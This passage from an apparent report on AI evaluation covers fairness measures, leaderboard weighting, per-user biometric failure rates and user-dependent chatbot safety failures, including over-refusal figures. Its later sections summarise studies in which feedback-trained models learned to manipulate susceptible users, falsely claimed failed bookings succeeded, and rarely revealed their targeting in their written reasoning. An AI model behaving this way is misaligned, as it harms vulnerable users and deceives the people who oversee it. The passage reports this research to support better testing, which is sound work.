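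NIST faced this problem when drafting a report on summary measures in 2022. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the agency wanted a measure that would not score an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another worse than an algorithm that was less accurate for both. It found no measure ideal, but its leading candidate was the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. Almost all the algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this measure for false non-matches, but their scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

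The same article shows how a company can pick a flattering comparison. Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups. In NIST's July 2022 results, the algorithm's highest false match rate for any group was 20.63 times the geometric mean across groups. Both could be true, because NIST's summary covers more groups. NIST's current tables compare false match rates across five regions, five age bands and two sexes, so a company that mentions only a few of those 50 combinations can leave out the worst.

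### Measures that disagree

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests how well language models that accept images can compare faces, briefly reviews several competing ways to summarize error rates across groups. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses the largest differences between groups, and the Inequity Rate uses ratios. Both combine the gap in false matches with the gap in false non-matches, but they can reflect different problems. Suppose false match rates range from 0.001% to 0.1% across groups, and false non-match rates from 1% to 2%. The gap in false matches is 0.099 percentage points, or a factor of 100, and the gap in false non-matches is 1 percentage point, or a factor of 2. With equal weights, a measure based on differences will mostly reflect the false non-matches, and one based on ratios will mostly reflect the false matches.

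*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) sets out a way to check whether fairness measures agree, by computing gaps in false positives, false negatives and accuracy for the same model and groups. These gaps can conflict. If a model has 2% false positives and 8% false negatives for one group, and the reverse for another, a test with equal numbers of each kind of trial gives 95% accuracy for both, so the accuracy gap is zero even though each error rate differs by 6 points.

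The testing company Fime has studied fairness measures with academic partners. Its *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* explains that different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same biometric system. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, says the research shows that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. This seriously complicates certifying systems as fair, because a company could look for a measure that its product passes.

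Public health researchers have the same difficulty with differences in disease rates. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* advises that understanding an inequality often requires several summary measures, as well as knowing the separate figures behind them. That seems right for AI evaluators too. ISO/IEC don't say how large a gap is acceptable, and leave regulators and buyers to set a limit if they want one. Whoever sets one should choose the measure before seeing the results.

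### Weights and leaderboards

To learn about a rare group, a tester usually has to recruit more of its members than a random sample would contain. For the service at the start of this section, a tester might recruit 100 people from the small group and 100 others. At the original failure rates, about 40 people from the small group and 1 of the others would fail, for a raw average of 20.5%. That figure is far too high as an estimate for all users, because the small group makes up half of the test but only 2% of the population. Weighting the two rates by 2% and 98% brings the average back to 1.78%, which again hides the small group's 40% failure rate.

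In Part 1, ISO/IEC allow testers to weight results when the test crew doesn't represent the target population, for example because it has too many known problem cases. Testers must then report how they weighted the results, and should also report the error rate for each class of people. ISO/IEC also suggest weights when some people make many more attempts than others. If one person makes 900 requests with 9 failures, and 100 others make one request each with 20 failures in total, the pooled failure rate is 2.9%, but it is 19.8% if each person counts equally.

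AI leaderboards also have weights, but often nobody chose them. On LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, so each topic's weight depends on how often visitors ask about it. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development, which suggests that software developers had a large influence on the ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of these even though the answers often barely differed.

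Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models in each. The correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for some categories, such as home maintenance, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. The models are now old, but a current leaderboard with one overall ranking could mislead readers in the same way.

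The researchers built a tool that lets people choose and weight the categories they care about. In a study with ten practitioners, it seemed to help them look beyond the overall ranking. The tool would help a school that wants a history tutor more than it would help a pupil with an unusual way of writing, because the categories describe topics, not the people who typed the prompts.

Some alignment evaluations test whether a model's opinions match those of the public, and averaging over groups can then cancel out errors in opposite directions. Averaging error rates can only dilute one group's failures, because error rates are never negative. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In the first group 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the second 20% do. A model meant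 to imitate each group reverses these shares, giving answer A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Averaged over both groups, the people and the model each choose A half of the time, so the overall match is perfect, even though the model's share of A answers is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### Average, equal weight or worst group

An evaluator can summarize the failure rates of different groups in three common ways. A population average weights each group by its share of users. An equal-weight average adds up the group rates and divides by the number of groups. A worst-group score is the highest rate. Here are the three summaries for three invented transcription services, where 90% of users have typical speech, 8% speak a rare dialect and 2% have impaired speech.

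| Failure rate | Service 1 | Service 2 | Service 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Rare dialect | 10% | 3% | 15% |
| Impaired speech | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| Population average | **2.5%** | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Equal-weight average | 17.0% | **13.0%** | 14.7% |
| Worst group | 40% | 34% | **25%** |

Each method produces a different winner. The population average best predicts the total number of failures, and it doesn't depend on how the evaluator defines the groups. It has the weakness described at the start of this section.

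Equal weighting stops large groups from dominating the result, and it rewards a developer as much for improving the service for dialect speakers as for improving it for everybody else. However, it gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. Splitting impaired speech into two groups with the same failure rate would raise its weight from a third to a half. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists both weighted and unweighted versions of an index of disparity, and notes that the choice between them involves considerations of equity. In biometrics, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking of the algorithms changes with the weight given to each age.

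A worst-group score gives the highest failure rate that people in any listed group might face. Unlike a ratio or a Gini coefficient, it can't improve just because the service gets worse for others. But it ignores everyone outside the worst group, so service 3 scores best even though it is the worst of the three for 98% of users. Chance also affects which small group looks worst, a problem covered in the later section on sample size.

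One objection is that the population average is the right measure if the aim is to do the most good overall. Per 1,000 sessions, service 3 has 3 fewer failures than service 1 for people with impaired speech and 31 more for everyone else. That trade is hard to justify if every failure is equally bad. A developer who has to pick one service for everyone and can't improve any of them may well be right to pick service 1.

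But failures often aren't equally bad. A typical user whose dictated message comes out wrong can type it, while someone whose stroke affected both speech and hands may have no other way to send it. Write *c* for the cost of a failure to someone with impaired speech, if a failure costs anyone else 1. The total cost per 1,000 sessions is then

- 17 + 8c for service 1
- 20.4 + 6.8c for service 2
- 48 + 5c for service 3

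Service 1 does the least harm if *c* is below about 3, service 2 if it is between 3 and 15, and service 3 if it is higher. So the person who cares only about total benefit needs the group rates too, because the averages of 2.5%, 2.7% and 5.3% aren't enough for this calculation.

Group rates can also show that combining the three services would work better than choosing one. If users could choose a service, or the developer could send each recording to the most suitable one, typical speakers would get service 1, dialect speakers service 2 and people with impaired speech service 3. The population average would fall to 1.64%, lower than that of any single service, and nobody would be worse off. ISO/IEC call this differential treatment and give the example of separate face recognition models for men and women. It only works if the system can identify which service a person needs. If it sends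 someone to the wrong one, that person could have a higher failure rate than under a single service.

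## Individuals who are failed again and again

A failure rate averaged over a group, or over all users, doesn't show whether a system fails everyone occasionally or a few people every time. To find out, a tester needs the per-user failure rate, the share of each person's attempts that fail.

Retries don't help if the same people fail every time, as with the office lock described earlier. The table below shows three invented locks that each wrongly reject 5% of attempts. Lock A rejects each employee 5% of the time. Lock B always rejects the same 5% of employees and never rejects anyone else. Lock C rejects a tenth of the employees 41% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. Most real systems probably fall between A and B, as lock C does.

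| Employees still outside after | Lock A | Lock B | Lock C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two tries | 0.25% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Three tries | 0.0125% | 5% | 0.69% |

If employee *i* has a failure rate of *u*ᵢ, and one try doesn't affect the next, the share of *n* employees still outside after *k* tries is

(u₁ᵏ + u₂ᵏ + … + uₙᵏ) / n

For a given average, this share is smallest when everyone has the same rate, so a tester who cubes the average failure rate gets the lowest possible estimate. Tries a few seconds apart are also linked in other ways. For example, a wet finger is usually still wet on the next try.

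### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

The best-known study of such differences concerns speaker recognition, in which software decides whether a recorded voice belongs to a particular person. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, had good reason to look for them. In an evaluation the year before, picking different random sets of speakers had changed the false match rate by a factor of nine. They defined four types of speaker:

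- Sheep are the majority, for whom the system works reasonably well.
- Goats are hard to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of false non-matches.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, so a disproportionate share of false matches occur when other people's voices are compared with theirs.
- Wolves are good at imitating others, so their own recordings cause a disproportionate share of false matches.

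The data came from NIST's 1998 evaluation of 12 systems on 500 speakers. To rule out other explanations, Doddington and colleagues used only recordings of women, made through one type of microphone. The test recordings lasted 30 seconds and came from different phone numbers than the enrolment recordings. This left 535 comparisons of 154 women with their own voices. For comparisons between different women, the researchers reran one system on every possible pairing and got 399,462 scores.

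They then tested the assumption that speakers did not differ. For goats, they applied the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and adds up the ranks for each speaker, to the 39 women with at least five test recordings each. If speakers did not differ, low scores should have been scattered among them, but some women kept getting low scores, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. A related test, which ranks scores separately for each speaker or each voice model, gave equally significant results for lambs and wolves.

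The most goat-like quarter of the 39 women accounted for 75% of the false non-matches, but this figure is based on very few errors. The other 115 women had at least one comparison each, so these 39 had at most 420. The researchers had set the threshold for a false non-match rate of 1%, which implies about four errors, of which this quarter may have had three. The rank test is firmer evidence because it uses all the scores, including those of women whom the system never rejected.

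Doddington and colleagues thought speakers were more likely to be goatish, lambish or wolfish to varying degrees than to fall into four separate kinds. They also warned that the cause might be something associated with the speaker, such as her phone, rather than her voice.

### Worms, doves, chameleons and phantoms

A goat gets low scores against their own reference, and a lamb or wolf gets high scores against other people. Dunstone and Yager (2009), in *Biometric System and Data Analysis*, combined the two measures to define four more types:

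| Type | Scores against own reference | Scores against other people | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | High | Low | None |
| Chameleon | High | High | False matches |
| Phantom | Low | Low | False non-matches |
| Worm | Low | High | Both |

They recommend plotting each person as a point, with one measure on each axis. They generally use average scores because error counts depend on the threshold and, in an accurate system, most people have no errors to count. The drawback is that a low average score doesn't always lead to errors.

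Yager and Dunstone (2010), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, extended the analysis to faces, fingerprints, irises, speech and typing rhythm. *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie* also found goats, lambs and wolves in a set of face photos.

The labels are easy to overinterpret. In *Zooplots for Speaker Recognition with Tall and Fat Animals*, Alexander, Forth and colleagues describe the usual rule, which defines a worm as someone in the lowest quarter for scores against their own reference and the highest quarter for scores against others. If the two measures were unrelated, one person in 16 would be a worm by chance, even in a system that never made an error. Alexander and colleagues also record how much each person's scores vary, because steady and erratic scores can have the same average.

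### Do the types belong to people?

In *Biometric zoos*, Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) asked whether someone who is a goat for one algorithm and data set is also a goat for another. If so, one round of testing could identify the people who need help. If not, the label describes a combination of person, software and recording conditions.

The evidence mostly supports the second view. Paone and Flynn (2011), in *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, ran three algorithms on the same iris images. A third of the people were weak users for only one of the three. A quarter fell into a weak category with one eye but not the other. For faces, *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) reports that pose, blur and noise affect a person's scores against strangers, so a bad photo can make someone look like a lamb.

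In *The Biometric Menagerie*, a critique of the concept it is named after, Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012) tested one set of iris images under 12 combinations of software settings. The same image was the worst goat in eight of the 12 tests. Seven different images were the worst wolf in at least one test, but none in more than four. One eye was the worst goat with one combination and the worst wolf with another. Tracking only the most extreme image exaggerates the instability, because a tiny change in scores can swap first and second place. Still, the results suggest that being hard to recognise is a more stable property than being easily mistaken for others.

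The largest study of persistence, *The Myth of Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005), concerns fingerprints. In the early 2000s, US officials often said that about 2% of people could not give usable fingerprints. The study traced this claim to a report that about 2% of the *fingerprints* in an immigration database were too damaged to match. Concluding from this that 2% of *people* have unusable fingers assumes that the system works like lock B. The report also included repeated tests of 100 people, two of whom had no visible ridges, but with so few people the true share could have been anywhere from zero to 4.7%.

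Hicklin and colleagues studied 6,000 people who had each given prints of both index fingers at least ten times at the US border in the first half of 2004. They used two accurate matching programs to compare ten prints of each finger with one another. They called a comparison hard to match if accepting its score would also mean accepting at least 1% of strangers.

| How often a given finger was hard to match | People out of 6,000 |
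|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| More than half the time | 0 to 2 |
| At least a quarter of the time | 4 to 18 |
| At least once | about 380 |

Almost everyone who had a bad result also had good ones. If someone's right finger was hard to match, the chance that their left finger was hard to match on the same occasion rose from 0.7% to 13%. Worn skin on both hands could explain this, but so could a careless operator or hands that were dry that day.

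Poor image quality was much more persistent. Most of the poor-quality prints came from 3.3% of the people, and for about six people all ten prints of a finger were poor, which would have had a practically zero chance of happening if quality were unrelated to the person. The matching programs could still match most of these prints, but weaker software might have rejected the same people repeatedly. Hicklin and colleagues therefore distinguish between people who are harder to match than others and people who are actually hard to match.

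These results may not apply to other populations. People who enter the United States ten times in six months are mostly flight crews and business travellers, and the data excluded amputees. Hicklin and colleagues expect more hard-to-match prints among manual labourers and elderly people.

Since so much depends on the system, a tester who finds a goat should look for the cause. Dunstone and Yager argue that behaviour usually matters more than physical features. For example, someone who presses too hard on a scanner distorts the print every time, and an operator could show them how to press more lightly. Dunstone and Yager are sceptical of giving each person their own threshold. A goat would need a low one, which would make their account the easiest to break into.

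### Ordering people by failure rate

ISO/IEC suggest a chart for tests in which people make several attempts. The tester calculates each person's false non-match rate and draws one bar per person, in increasing order of that rate. In this example, 20 people make 20 attempts on each of the three locks, and every lock rejects 20 of its 400 attempts.

| Lock | Rejections per person, in increasing order |
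|---|---|
| A | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 3 3 |
| B | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 20 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 7 9 |

Lock A's users get uneven results even though they all have the same underlying failure rate. The two unluckiest have an observed failure rate of 15%, three times the average, and would probably do better in a second test. A tester should therefore compare the chart with what chance alone would produce. Seven rejections in 20 attempts, for example, would be extremely unlikely for someone with a true failure rate of 5%.

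The chart is useless if each person makes only one attempt, because all three locks would then typically show 19 people with no rejections and one with a rejection rate of 100%.

For false matches, ISO/IEC suggest two such charts, one ordered by stored reference and one by the person presenting the sample. The charts can reveal "golden faces", their term for a small set of faces involved in most of the false matches. The cause may be easy to fix. Dunstone and Yager say that in accurate iris systems, one or two poor images have sometimes caused almost all the false matches, and that re-enrolling those people can cut the false match rate by a factor of ten.

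A chart of false non-match rates omits anyone who never enrolled, such as the roughly 290 disabled participants in the UK passport trial who had no iris reference. A tester who wants to include everyone the system fails should draw a second version that assigns these people a false non-match rate of 100%.

### Repeated runs of an AI model

AI evaluators also repeat their tests, but usually by asking the same question again. They can count an item as solved only if the model succeeds on all *k* attempts, as well as reporting pass@*k*, which requires only one success. If the attempts are independent and the model is right with probability *p* on each, it gets all *k* right with probability pᵏ. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore gets all five attempts right only 59% of the time. For answers marked on a scale, evaluators can report the worst of the *k* marks.

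These measures show whether a model is reliable on a task, which matters to anyone who depends on a single answer, but not whether it keeps failing the same people. Suppose a model solves all 100 items in a test on all five attempts, and every item is in standard English. It scores 100%, but it might still misunderstand the same dialect speaker every day. Another model could score low because it makes occasional mistakes that affect all users equally.

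Repeated runs can show that failures are concentrated in particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on question templates in which some values change. It measured the distance between the distribution of failures over those values and an even spread. The distance is 0 if every value causes the same share of failures and close to 1 if one value out of many causes them all. For most of the models, the largest distance reached 0.9.

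Whether that harms particular people depends on who sends those inputs. Anyone might run into a troublesome number in an arithmetic problem, but if the troublesome value is a surname, the same family will have trouble with every form they ask the model to fill in.

### Records linked by user

To detect persistent failures, an evaluator needs each user's results on several tasks, linked by an identifier. Two tasks per user are enough for a rough check. If the model fails 5% of users on each task and the failures are unrelated, it should fail about 0.25% of users on both. If it fails 1.7% on both, as lock C does with two tries, some users have a much higher failure rate than others.

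The tasks also have to be comparable. A student who brings only hard statistics problems will see the model fail more often than someone who asks for recipes, even if the model understands both equally well. An evaluator could avoid this by giving everyone the same tasks and letting them phrase the requests in their own words. Running each person's exact request several times would then help separate bad luck from a consistent problem with how the model handles that person's wording.

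In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) write that no existing infrastructure routinely links whole conversations to outcomes defined by users. They built a browser extension that does this for ChatGPT. A user submits a conversation with a satisfaction rating and a note on its purpose and how it went, and a random identifier links that person's submissions.

In a two-week pilot, the researchers analysed 194 conversations from 25 college students. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that it had not met their goal. By that standard, 45 conversations (about 23%) failed, although the average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5. Failures were more common in conversations with follow-up prompts (30%) than in those with a single prompt (12%).

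Ojewale and colleagues break the failures down by type of request and topic, not by student, so their results don't show whether the same students had trouble repeatedly, though their records could. If each of the 25 students had submitted eight conversations, and every conversation had the same 23% chance of failure, about three students would have had no failures, and probably at most one would have had five or more. If instead half the students had no failures and a few had six or seven, the failures would clearly be concentrated among certain students.

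However, the students chose which conversations to submit, so a per-student failure rate from this pilot would reflect their choices as well as ChatGPT's performance. Users also adapt to failure. One frustrated student fell back on simple tasks they knew ChatGPT could do well, which could lower that student's failure rate without any improvement in the model. Assigning the tasks would avoid this problem and give evaluators better data for checking whether a model singles out susceptible users, a danger the next section covers.

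### Whether group labels are enough

The speaker study is evidence that failure rates by group are not an adequate substitute for linked records, which are scarce. All of the women were in the same group by sex and microphone type, yet the system recognised some much more easily than others. The differences within a group can also be larger than the gap between groups. In the study of Whisper and aphasia, the average word error rates of people with and without aphasia differed by about 13 percentage points. Within each group, the best and worst individual rates were at least 78 points apart.

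In a hypothetical example of what an evaluator could miss, two groups of 1,000 people use a chatbot that fails most of them on 2% of requests but fails some of them on 62%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 2% failure rate | 950 | 900 |
| People with a 62% failure rate | 50 | 100 |
| Group failure rate | 5% | 8% |

The groups' failure rates differ by 3 points, while the rates of people within each group differ by as much as 60. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in per-user failure rates. A developer who offered extra help to group 2 would reach 900 people who hardly needed it and miss 50 people in group 1 who needed it.

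Group error rates still have a big practical advantage because measuring them doesn't require many attempts per person. NIST's 2019 face recognition study had about two photos per person, far too few to estimate most individuals' error rates, but it included enough people to measure large gaps between groups. Groups also matter in their own right when the law forbids discrimination against them, or when a shared cause of errors affects nearly all their members.

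An evaluator can calculate per-user failure rates without asking anyone for a diagnosis, ethnicity or first language, although keeping linked records carries privacy risks. Dunstone and Yager expect that if one person has a particular problem with a system, others probably have it too. An evaluator could therefore start with the people who have the highest failure rates and look for what they have in common. They might share a trait that no one had listed as a group, such as a habit of putting three requests in one sentence.

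## Safety failures that depend on who the user is

A chatbot's safeguards are its safety training and any filters around it. They can fail by allowing harm, as when the chatbot encourages someone who is planning suicide, or by blocking legitimate help, as when it refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses. The missed-harm rate is the share of dangerous conversations in which the safeguards fail to act, and the over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate conversations they block. These errors resemble false matches and false non-matches in biometric testing, respectively.

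Suppose a filter gives each conversation a risk score and replaces the model's answer with a refusal and a helpline number when the score exceeds a threshold. Most users describe danger plainly. A few only hint at it, so their conversations get lower scores. A few others get higher scores because they use violent language about harmless things ("this exam will kill me"). Suppose also that 1% of the conversations in each of these three groups are dangerous.

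| | Plain writers | Users who hint | Users who exaggerate | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 960 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Missed | 19 (2%) | 6 (30%) | 0 (0%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Legitimate conversations | 95,040 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Refused | 475 (0.5%) | 0 (0%) | 317 (16%) | 792 (0.8%) |

The pooled rates look good, but the filter misses nearly a third of the dangerous conversations with people who hint and refuses about one in six legitimate conversations with people who exaggerate. Moving the threshold improves results for one group and worsens them for the other, as moving a common threshold in face recognition does when groups' scores differ. Dividing the 25 missed cases by all 100,000 conversations gives 0.025%, which looks even better but doesn't measure the share of dangerous conversations that the filter misses.

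### A model that learned whom to manipulate

The filter in this example applies the same rule to everyone. Training can also teach a model to behave differently towards different people, and users' own ratings could be one cause. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on one such rating, the "Love" reactions that people gave to Meta's chatbot. The researchers noticed that this signal sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom gave refusals a "Love" reaction, and they used a separate safety signal alongside it.

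Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model on both groups. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

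The four settings were therapy-like chats, ticket bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. When all users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking setting, for example, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through.

For the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. Each message came with a profile of the user. Susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a bad habit such as gambling. The other users' profiles suggested that they made their own decisions, and they did not reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate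 advice.

In their own summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers also report that harm to susceptible users hardly depended on how many of them there were. They suspect that the number of examples matters more than the share. The selection step probably also helps explain the result. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would come from susceptible users, and the researchers would keep the ten with the highest ratings as positive examples. A single harmful reply in the top ten would be 0.6% of the batch but 10% of the positive examples.

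This would barely change an average over all users. If 2% of users are susceptible, then even if the trained model encouraged harm in 90% of conversations with them, the pooled rate would be only 1.8%. A standard benchmark could miss the problem entirely, because its questions don't include the user profile that triggers the behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. In the discussion below the summary, one of the researchers guessed that adding the susceptible users' traits to the benchmark questions would produce much worse scores.

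Neither obvious remedy fully worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

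In two follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible. In the first, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. Comparing results by age, sex and language would have missed this. Per-user failure rates could reveal it if the test users had profiles like those of real users. In the second, the profiles were identical, so the model had to work out from the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users, so its mistakes also affected users who had never rewarded harm.

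All these users were simulated, and their profiles often stated the relevant trait. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers. This argument reasonably supports the claim that targeting *can* emerge, but the experiment does not estimate how often it does.

### Later experiments on targeting

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 older open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 10. Their main measure was the difference in scores between susceptible users and the others.

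Larger models did less selective harm in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between model size and the gap was −0.84. They did more in the advice and political settings, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72. The therapy instructions told the model to act as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable. In the other settings, the model had to infer susceptibility from cues in the user's writing, such as an approval-seeking tone. When the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one, the correlation moved towards the therapy result.

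The larger models therefore seem to have been more careful when told that someone was vulnerable, and better at exploiting a hint. This is a problem for testers, because a model may behave more carefully with a simulated user labelled "vulnerable" than it would without the label.

Only one of seven safety benchmarks, a test of sycophancy, helped much in predicting which models would develop a gap, and it did not work in the therapy setting. The models' behaviour before training did not predict the gap either. Three models from the same family all started the therapy setting with no gap but had very different gaps after training. A developer who trains on user feedback should therefore repeat the comparison between users after training.

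In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when summaries of past conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically. The model learned to do this, and its written reasoning rarely explained why it contradicted some users and not others. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the answers it gives different users.

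Biddulph and Carroll also left the model unchanged and had a second model rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. The strategy was usually explicit in the rewritten instructions, and deleting the passages that described it reduced the behaviour. Both later studies used equal numbers of susceptible and other users, so they support the finding that models can learn to target people but do not retest the 2% figure.

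### Users in crisis

Even a tiny share of a popular chatbot's users can be many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

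| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column applies the same shares to the more than one billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The October 2025 shares seem to be the latest that OpenAI has published, and they may have changed since. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

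The groups look even smaller as a share of messages than as a share of users. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, compared with 0.07% of users.

The estimates are also uncertain because rare conditions are hard to detect. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the measured share would be 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI describe this trade-off and warn that their figures may change materially as their methods improve.

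If ChatGPT failed every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, its success rate over all users would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. OpenAI therefore also tests such conversations separately. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 responded as desired 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so such scores depend partly on whose judgement the grading follows.

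These scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails people in practice, because OpenAI chose cases that were likely to go wrong. For real traffic, OpenAI reports that undesired responses about self-harm fell by an estimated 65%. Without the underlying rate, a reader can't tell whether that means a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people got one response, the first would leave 42,000 people a week with an undesired response, and the second 4,200.

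In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation outside the AI companies, published a larger evaluation. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models, using anonymised information about real conversations from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing or role-play about suicide. These cases are difficult in the same way as the hints in the example above, because a story may be only a story or may be the user's way of talking about themselves.

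Testers who recruit by diagnosis may miss many of the people at risk. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were first episodes of psychosis. Many of these patients presumably had no earlier diagnosis to disclose.

Researchers have also examined the chat logs of people who came to harm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the logs of psychologically harmed users. Such logs are good evidence of what a failure looks like, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for vulnerable users because they leave out the people whom the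 chatbot helped or did not affect.

### Minors

Some safeguards for teenagers work only if several steps succeed in turn. To alert a parent, a chatbot has to identify the user as a minor, detect the danger and send the message. If these steps succeed 90%, 80% and 95% of the time, the parent hears about only 68% of the dangerous conversations. Testing with an account already marked as a teenager's skips the first step and would give a success rate of 76%.

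In October 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the teen version of ChatGPT and found failures in five key areas. The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of failures in the last step of those safeguards, the alerts to parents. An evaluation that graded only ChatGPT's replies would have missed these failures.

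### One answer, two safety grades

Whether an answer is safe can depend on who acts on it. Advice to fast for a day is harmless for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety grade changes when the grader knows the user's circumstances.

They took six questions on each of eight themes in health and personal finance, based on posts on the forum site Reddit, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An LLM judge then graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular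 profile. The approximate grades were:

| User | Health answers | Finance answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5 | 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 | 5 |
| High vulnerability | 3 | 3 |

The answers were identical, so the differences came entirely from what the judge knew. The evaluator should report each level separately, since a few highly vulnerable users would barely affect an average.

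Users might make the answers safer by describing their situation. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. One version used the facts that users said they were most likely to mention, and the other used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither version fully closed the gap.

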